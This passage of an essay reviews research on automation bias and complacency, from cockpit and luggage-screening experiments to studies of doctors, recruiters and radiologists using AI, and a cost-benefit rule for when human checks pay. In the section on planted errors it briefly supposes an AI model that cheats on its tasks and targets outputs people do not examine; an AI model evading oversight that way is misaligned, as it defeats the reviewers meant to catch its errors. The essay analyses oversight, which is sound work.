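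On the few events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The extra failures are omission errors. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students made a commission error by following it about 65% of the time. Students have no professional reputation or passengers to protect, so these rates might not apply to a real cockpit.

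Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with 25 airline pilots, published in 1998. The pilots flew a simulator with highly automated displays and missed about half of the automation failures the researchers had planted. At one point a message announced an engine fire, but the other engine indications were normal, and a real fire would have affected several of them. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, the pilots said such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire.

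Their response can be defended, because an airliner can fly with one engine off, while an ignored engine fire may destroy it. A pilot who waits for more evidence takes the larger risk. But some pilots later described other signs of fire that had not been there. If they had knowingly accepted a weak warning because the stakes were high, they would not have needed to remember stronger evidence. False memories like these also make it harder to find out afterwards whether someone checked, because a reviewer may sincerely report that she looked at the evidence and that it supported the machine.

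In later simulator experiments by the same group, crews of two made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone. Both pilots were looking at the same automated display, as all the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had been.

### Why people miss rare errors

Improving a machine makes its errors rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants had to say whether each picture contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

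It arises partly because a person searching for something has to decide when to give up. After searching hundreds of pictures and finding nothing, she learns that giving up early is almost always right, and she starts saying "nothing there" sooner. She also demands stronger evidence before saying she has found something, because most of the odd shapes she notices turn out to be harmless. Both changes can happen even when she is rested and careful.

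In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggested that many misses came from pressing a familiar key too quickly. Wolfe's group then used harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. Experience does not remove the effect either. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is very rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

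Fewer errors can get through even when a reviewer misses a larger share of them. If an AI system makes a mistake in half of 1,000 reports and a reviewer misses 7% of the mistakes, 35 faulty reports go out. If the system improves until only ten reports are wrong and the reviewer now misses 30% of those, three go out. Customers are much better off with the second system, but the reviewer now catches seven mistakes instead of 465 and still has to examine all 1,000 reports. This is only an illustration, using miss rates from experiments with luggage pictures, but it shows why a manager or the reviewer might reasonably ask what the review is for.

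### An active shift of attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain the accumulated experiments with a single account. Researchers had treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because in both cases the person gives too little attention to the information that would reveal the machine's error.

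Their model starts with a person's *complacency potential*, her tendency to rely on automation without checking it. This depends on her general attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent she has found the particular system. The tendency leads her to neglect the automated task mainly when other tasks compete for her attention. She then looks at fewer of the raw readings, or looks at them without taking them in. If the machine is wrong, she makes an omission or a commission error.

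The model also has two feedback loops. Each time the person skips a check and nothing bad follows, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. When she notices a failure, she trusts the machine less and goes back to checking the raw readings. With a good machine, the first loop runs constantly, but the second runs only when the machine fails and she finds out. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, whose GPS had long been reliable, had mostly experienced the first.

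Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as an active shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which people make when they have too much to do. The participants in the 1993 experiment were busy the whole time and had to steer manually. Leaving the gauges to a system that caught most malfunctions was a sensible way to find time for steering, even though it made them miss two-thirds of the system's failures.

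People can look at the right information and still miss a problem. In one experiment they reviewed, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, in the participants' line of sight, and people still monitored the automated task poorly. In others, participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it. An employer who records which documents a reviewer opens can therefore prove that she opened the plumber's report, but not that she compared it with the summary.

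Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation affects experts as well as novices in this way, and that neither ordinary practice nor instructions to verify the machine's output solve the problem. The false fire warning is one piece of evidence about experts. In another study, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Longer training on the manual task did not make people better at monitoring once the task was automated.

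One kind of training did help. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience the automation's failures during training instead of only warning them that it could fail. These participants later checked more of the relevant information, though a few still followed a wrong diagnosis. This fits the model's second feedback loop, since the training exposed people to failures they would otherwise have had to wait for. It also suggests that "training does not help" is too strong a summary of the evidence.

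Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers at desktop computers, and researchers still disagree about how far the results apply to professionals at work. The disagreement was sharpest over the *lumberjack effect*, the claim that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write that an earlier analysis of 18 studies supported the claim, but they acknowledge that few of those studies involved real operators in realistic settings.

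Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had tested professional crews in a nuclear plant simulator and found that crews with more automation did no worse when something broke. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had broken, while the automation, a computer that guided operators through their procedures, kept working. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. They added that the study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and that operators reported feeling less involved when there was more automation. These are good reasons to doubt that the nuclear study refutes the effect, but they aren't evidence that it occurs in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues call an open question.

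### A label that blames the operator

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) rejected the idea of complacency itself. *Human factors and folk models* uses it as the main example of a *folk model*, an everyday notion that researchers have mistaken for a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

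The complaint about evidence is easiest to see in an accident investigation. An investigator may say that the second officer ignored the red lights because he was complacent, then cite the ignored lights as evidence of his complacency. Only noticing the error could have counted against the diagnosis, and then there would have been no accident to explain. Calling him complacent also ends the inquiry at the person nearest to the failure, since it gives investigators no reason to ask why the installer left the alarm unconnected or why the autopilot's makers did not program it to check for invalid data.

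Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered in 2008 by defending three related concepts that Dekker, Hollnagel and David Woods had criticised in similar terms: trust in automation, mental workload and *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily signals such as eye movements, and people's own reports, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. A concept that researchers can measure independently of the failure it is supposed to explain is not circular, and predictions based on it can turn out to be false.

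The same defence works for complacency in the laboratory. Thackray and Touchstone looked for it and did not find it, so evidence can count against it. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked away from the gauges before a failure. But investigators usually have no such measurements from a ship's bridge or an aircraft's cockpit, and Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies there. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, now warns that use of the term is sometimes disputed.

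The two sides are closer on what to do about the problem. If complacency is a shift of attention that depends on workload and the machine's record, and if instructions do not cure it, then reprimanding a pilot for it is useless. In their 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used a separate term, *abuse*, for the practice among designers and managers of automating a task without considering the effect on the operator. So even the researchers who studied complacency did not hold the operator solely responsible.

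Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take the argument further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticising the habit of treating people as unreliable machine parts whose variations in performance a designer should eliminate. They do not discuss complacency by name. They distinguish *work-as-imagined*, the job as managers and designers picture it, from *work-as-done*, the job as people actually do it. Because designers can't foresee every situation, systems function only when people adapt. In one of their examples, technicians in an operating theatre went through an elaborate series of steps before each operation to get a usable blood pressure display from a new monitoring system. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

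The hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty* show how the two kinds of work can differ. The master imagined that plotting by hand would verify the ship's position, but the officers took the numbers from the nearest receiver, which satisfied the instruction without verifying the position. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend that designers ask workers about such gaps, using blunt questions such as what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". If someone had asked the officers that before June 1995, one of them might have mentioned the plots.

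Their case is weaker as an account of monitoring. People do adapt, but the participants who neglected the gauges to keep up with their steering missed the failures because they had adapted. Calling human variability "an indispensable asset" does not help a designer predict when people will adapt by catching an error and when they will adapt by no longer looking for one. The monitoring experiments do help, because they show that people stop looking when the automation is steadily reliable and other work competes for their attention.

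### Which skills pilots lose

Attention is useful only to someone who can recognise a problem. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots for the deskilling that Bainbridge had predicted. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator through routine and unusual situations, with different amounts of automation, and graded their performance.

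The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a moving map, they often made mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position and deciding which navigational step came next. They also struggled to recognise when an instrument had failed.

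This differs from the loss of manual control that Bainbridge described, and it is worse for anyone whose job is to check. A pilot who is out of practice at flying by hand may land roughly, but she will know that she has to take over. She may never realise this if she can't tell that an instrument has failed, or if she loses track of her position when the map is gone. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could all steer a ship, but on the last evening they needed the habit of asking whether the lights and buoys around them matched the map.

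Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots during the flights what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks when it was off. In a companion study, Casner and Jonathan Schooler found that automation freed pilots to think ahead. Planning and other wider aspects of the flight made up 56% of their reported thoughts when they used more automation, compared with 29% when they used less. But even though the pilots knew a researcher was grading them, about a fifth of their thoughts had nothing to do with flying when everything was going to plan, compared with 7% when something was going wrong.

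The researchers suggested that pilots keep their mental skills if they stay engaged while supervising the automation, for example by working out the next step before the computer displays it. They could not show that wandering thoughts had caused the weakness, because they had only 16 pilots and no record of how well each had flown years earlier. Pilots who were never good at navigating without a map may find it harder to follow what the automation is doing, and so have less to think about while it flies.

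## The case that checking less is often reasonable

Moray and Inagaki objected to complacency research in 2000, arguing that nobody can call a person complacent until someone works out how often an ideal monitor would look. Otherwise, in words quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency: A Useful Concept in Safety Investigations?*, to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Their objection leads to the cost-benefit explanation, because an ideal monitor of a very reliable machine might hardly look at it.

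### How often an ideal monitor would look

Even an ideal monitor misses things. Suppose an operator watches a tank whose pressure takes at least ten minutes to climb from normal to dangerous, and a pump that can fail within seconds. Looking at the tank every nine minutes is enough, and looking every minute would waste attention that the pump needs. If the pump fails while she is looking at the tank, she misses the failure even though she divided her attention as well as anyone could. According to SKYbrary, detecting a signal also depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence the person wants before acting, neither of which depends on how often she looks.

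The ideal way to divide attention is very hard to work out for a real control room. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works it out for a flight simulator with several tasks, one of them automated, by scoring how inefficient each way of dividing attention is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. That improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, which is supposed to make people neglect a machine more as they get used to it.

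### When a check pays

The calculation is simpler for someone who reviews documents, because she can consider one item at a time. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss that the error would cause the person deciding whether to check, and *c* is the cost of the check.

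Suppose, for illustration, that the AI system used by the insurer's claims handler gets 2% of claims wrong, and each wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000. Opening a file costs $5 of the handler's time and gives her a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one. On average the check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $10, which is more than it costs. If the insurer buys a better system that gets only 0.4% of claims wrong, the same check saves $2, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 1%. Below that rate, with these numbers, the insurer is better off if the handler rubber-stamps claims by approving them without opening the files.

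With the 2% system, if the handler bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the check is worth $1 to her. If the $5 of time comes out of her own quota, it is reasonable for her to skip the check, even though it is worth $10 to the insurer and skipping it leaves the insurer worse off. The $10 may also be too low, because it need not include what the family with the flooded kitchen loses if their claim is wrongly refused.

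The rule leaves out the harm a checker does by overturning correct output. Suppose the handler wrongly reverses 1% of correct recommendations, and each reversal also costs $1,000. At an error rate of 2%, these reversals cost $9.80 per claim (0.98 × 0.01 × $1,000), which cancels nearly all of the $10 that her checking saves. Her time costs another $5, so the insurer would be better off without the check.

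### Who sets the numbers

The three explanations for rubber-stamping partly concern different terms in this rule. Employers set *c* when they decide how many claims a handler must finish and how much paperwork an override takes. They also set much of *L* by deciding who bears the loss from a mistake. A handler's experience with the machine determines her estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Her competence determines *d*, which is close to zero if she can't tell a burst pipe from a slow leak.

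Faster AI can make it reasonable to check less, even if the AI is no more accurate. According to an online demonstration by the Cognitive Dynamics Lab, people whose main task takes longer should check more, because looking something up then adds relatively less time. The reverse applies when AI cuts a handler's work on a claim from twenty minutes to one. A five-minute check used to add a quarter to the handler's time, but now makes the work take six times as long.

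The attention explanation is still distinct, because it implies that people look less than even their own estimates of the risk would justify. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message, and later said that such a message was not enough, may be an example. The cost-benefit explanation also has a weakness, because its defenders can make almost any behaviour look reasonable afterwards by picking suitable values for the four terms, much as an investigator can diagnose complacency after any accident. Testing it requires changing one term in advance and seeing whether people check more or less.

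### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) varied the AI's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and asked them to judge the candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured this ability, so he knew the right answers. He gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a very good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

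Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the candidate it recommended. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI, who kept putting effort into the applications and got better at using its advice. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Since all the recruiters knew in advance how good their AI was, they could have trusted it without first seeing a long run of correct recommendations. They apparently adjusted their effort to what they had been told about *p*.

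Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model of why this might happen. In the model, a recruiter learns from the AI's score how likely a candidate is to be good. She can go with the likelier answer or make an effort that always reveals whether the candidate is good. She makes the effort only when her chance of being wrong is greater than its cost. This is the rule above with both *d* and the loss from a wrong decision set to 1.

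The model gives the following results if half of the candidates are good and a check costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, the recruiter makes more mistakes, because she now trusts it on many applications that she used to check. She is still better off, since she saves more in effort than she loses in accuracy. Whether her employer is better off depends on what it can do with the time she saves. With an even more accurate AI, she makes fewer mistakes than she did at 75%.

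Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get the best decisions from people by giving them a worse AI. That advice makes sense only if people can add something the AI lacks. The recruiters with the perfect AI could have got every answer right by following it blindly. With a high-quality AI, experienced recruiters did worse than beginners because they relied more on their own judgement.

### When people make the machine's answers worse

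Other experiments have found the same problem with people who second-guess a better machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

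Whether working together helped depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, working with the AI beat the people alone by 0.46, according to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Where the AI was better, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell which of the AI's suggestions to ignore, while people who are worse at it accept some of the AI's errors and override some of its right answers.

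Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). We can't tell whether that shortfall has grown from the 0.23 found in 2024, because the margin of error on the new figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52.

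This is evidence that human review can lower the quality of an AI's output as well as slow it down, and the case for checking less becomes stronger in any task where AI becomes better than its reviewers. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments differed enormously. Most of them also measured average performance, whereas an organisation may employ a checker mainly to stop one disastrous error a year. She could be worth her salary even if she makes the average decision slightly worse.

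Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. They caution that this is a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Half the reading in Swedish breast screening

A Swedish breast screening trial shows one way to divide the work. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or screening with AI support.

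In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks were hidden by default, and radiologists were told to display them only after reading the images themselves.

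The interim results, from the first 80,000 women, showed 44% less reading work with no fall in the number of cancers found. The reduction persisted in the full trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in 61,248 readings in the AI group, compared with 262 in 109,692 readings in the group without AI. That is one cancer for every 181 readings with AI and one for every 419 without it.

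Finding more cancers at screening could be misleading if radiologists were also missing dangerous ones, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have increased the rate by 20% or more. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

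The trial cut human reading by nearly half and measured no overall harm. One possible exception is lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without, though numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Screening programmes that did not assign women at random have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that after Denmark's national programme adopted AI, radiologists did a third less reading, found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

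In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not show that hospitals can do without the radiologist. The AI replaced the second reading of examinations with lower scores, where a second person had little left to find. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), a surgeon's argument for wider use of such systems, wrongly says that the AI read first and "the human read the hard ones".

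The radiologists also often disagreed with the AI. It classed 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of false alarms to this freedom to disagree. They also suggest that the radiologists' growing trust in the AI may help explain why the increase in cancers found was larger in the whole trial (29%) than in the interim results (20%). If so, performance improved as trust grew, although the difference may also be due to chance.

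These radiologists had favourable conditions for checking. Most of them read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, they had the original images in front of them, and they formed a view before seeing the AI's marks. They also had a risk score that showed where cancer was likely. In terms of the rule, the hospitals had kept *d* high and used the AI to find the examinations with a high *p*. The insurer's handler, with one paragraph and four minutes, has neither a high *d* nor a way to find the cases with a high *p*.

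### Errors that repeat

The rule treats each error as separate, but AI errors often have a common cause. Suppose the insurer's system misreads every report from one plumbing company, and 0.4% of claims rely on those reports. Checking a random claim is worth $2 if it corrects that claim alone. If finding the error also leads the insurer to fix the fault and prevents twenty more wrong refusals, the loss avoided is $21,000 and the check is worth 0.004 × 0.5 × $21,000, or $42. So handlers who consider only the claim in front of them will check too little.

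Repeated errors are easier to find, because one successful check exposes the whole group. Errors are harder to catch when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. An ambiguous sentence in a plumber's report may mislead both the AI and the handler, and then *d* is lowest where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Using a second AI as the checker may not help. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their own AI agents, and they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

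### Errors that are rare and enormous

Consider an engineer who approves software changes, one in 100,000 of which would cause a failure costing $50 million. If a thorough review has an even chance of catching such a change, each review is worth $250, so it is worth doing even if it takes $50 of her time. But if she reviews 20 changes a day, she will encounter such a change about once in 23 years, so she won't learn from experience that her reviews are worthwhile. She also has much less than $50 million to lose. If the worst outcome for her is losing a job worth $200,000, each review is worth $1 to her.

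The economists Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2012) built a model of people who can think through only a limited number of situations in advance, to explain why so many were unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the model, people prepare least for an unlikely situation when it calls for actions unrelated to what they normally do, and when preparing is more useful if others prepare too. Both conditions could easily hold in a review team. Rejecting a change and halting a release requires very different actions from approving one, and a reviewer who raises the alarm achieves little if nobody else is ready to act. The economists also work out when society would be better off if people gave such situations more thought than they choose to.

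### Errors that someone plants

A low error rate is a poor reason to stop checking if checking keeps it low. Suppose a fraudster gains $1,000 when the insurer pays a false invoice and loses $9,000 when he gets caught. Fraud is unprofitable if his chance of getting caught is above 10%. If a check exposes half of the false invoices, the insurer has to check more than 20% of all invoices, chosen at random. This may deter fraud so well that handlers almost never find any. Each check, considered alone, then looks like a waste of $5, even though fraud would become profitable again if the insurer stopped checking.

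Attackers can also work out what a predictable policy of light checking will miss. If a software team reads only the large changes, an attacker will hide malicious code in a small one. An AI model that had learned to cheat on its tasks would pose the same problem if it could detect which of its outputs people examine.

### Judging the error rate from experience

Even for ordinary, independent errors, a person needs to know *p* before she can decide whether to check, and she can't estimate it reliably from her own experience. At an error rate of 2%, with an even chance of spotting each error, the handler finds an average of one error per hundred checks. She has a 37% chance of finding nothing in a hundred checks, even though every check was worth making. She could then reasonably conclude that the system is better than it is. Once she stops opening files, she stops getting evidence that might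 change her mind. Errors she looks at but fails to recognise also make the system seem better than it is, just as programmers can feel confident about faulty code.

People sometimes draw this kind of conclusion from much less evidence. In May 2015 a team of railway workers near Doncaster, England, had a near miss with a train. They had walked back along the track that morning without having the line closed, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. The team later agreed that complacency was a factor. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, would rather ask whether a person missed a risk or saw it and accepted it. A handler who thinks the system is wrong on one claim in a thousand, when it is wrong on one in fifty, has missed the risk. If the handler knows the true rate but skips the file because the claimant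 bears the loss, they have accepted a risk on someone else's behalf.

The insurer can estimate *p* far better than any of its handlers can. Specialists who recheck 1,000 randomly chosen claims thoroughly enough to find every error should find about 20 if the error rate is 2% and about four if it is 0.4%. The insurer would then know which side of the break-even point its system is on, at least for the kinds of error common enough to appear in a sample of that size.

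## What happens to doctors who rely on AI

An insurance claims handler who approves a wrong refusal may not have had time to read the file. Researchers can rule out time pressure from an employer by giving doctors wrong AI advice in an experiment. If the doctors still follow it, quotas can't be the only reason people approve a machine's errors.

### Two early experiments

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

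| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Even they got fewer than half of the grades right when the program was wrong, though the group had only five people, too few for a precise estimate.

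The table probably overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have prevented some errors the radiologists would have made alone. A radiologist who is unsure of her own grade and has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row also has some reason to defer to the program.

These figures are also hard to apply to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. If errors were rarer, radiologists might follow a larger share of the wrong advice.

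Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how well clinicians performed without AI advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On two cases without AI advice, they were right 73.0% of the time.

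They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have.

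Half of the participants also saw a heatmap explaining each prediction by showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Jabbour had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. But with the heatmaps, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the 2.3-point difference from accuracy without them could easily be due to chance.

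A heatmap helps only someone who understands what it implies about the model. A clinician can see that the bones are highlighted without concluding that the model has guessed the patient's age and is using it as a shortcut. Participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and people may take less care with an online survey than with a patient.

### Trained doctors and a chatbot

Neither of these experiments used a language model, which can present its advice as an argument. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested one in 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

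Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now well out of date. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

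Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors.

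*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, her eyelids drooped, and she grew weaker as the day went on. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease, and cited an electromyogram (a recording of electrical activity in the muscles) that was not in the file.

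A physician could have caught this error with the evidence in front of her. Physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about three times as long as the insurer's handler, and they were free to ignore the AI. A lack of time, evidence or authority therefore can't easily explain why scores fell. Some physicians may not have known enough, since one who rarely sees myasthenia gravis might not know what the antibodies mean. They may also have been less motivated because the patient was fictional.

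Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in this trial. The course may still have helped, but everyone took it, so we can't tell how untrained physicians would have done.

### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

Doctors who agree with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, choosing their own questions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only a random selection of them.

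When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So more than two-thirds of the agreement might have occurred without any influence from the AI, because a difficult case can mislead a doctor and a machine in the same way.

The AI's influence may explain the 17-point difference, but the study was small, so the difference could also be due to chance. Overall, the assistant did more good than harm. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. But they had no reference sources when working without it, the researchers chose hard cases, and the authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

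Studies that compare doctors with and without AI on the same images also suggest that experience can protect doctors from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels), and the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm in some of the healthy scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

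*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, similarly reports that when an AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' held steady. But Qazi's physicians did worse when the AI was wrong, so a medical degree doesn't always protect against AI errors. A doctor may be much better protected in a field where she could have made the diagnosis herself.

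Experience may help less when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

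These were omission errors, and they fit the attention explanation well. When an image has no mark, the reader has nothing specific to examine and reject, so she has to decide for herself where to look and when to stop. The study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so these percentages are not estimates of how often screening programmes miss cancer.

### Would a wrong colleague do the same harm?

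The diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that Qazi's result shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. The comparison group received sound advice from the same AI, and nobody received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial can't show that physicians deferred because the advice came from a machine.

To test this, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice and change only the name of the source. Another group, given no advice, would show how many errors doctors make on their own. Jabbour's survey included only one case with advice from a hypothetical colleague, and it always came last, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

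In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran the main part of this test with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who see many X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

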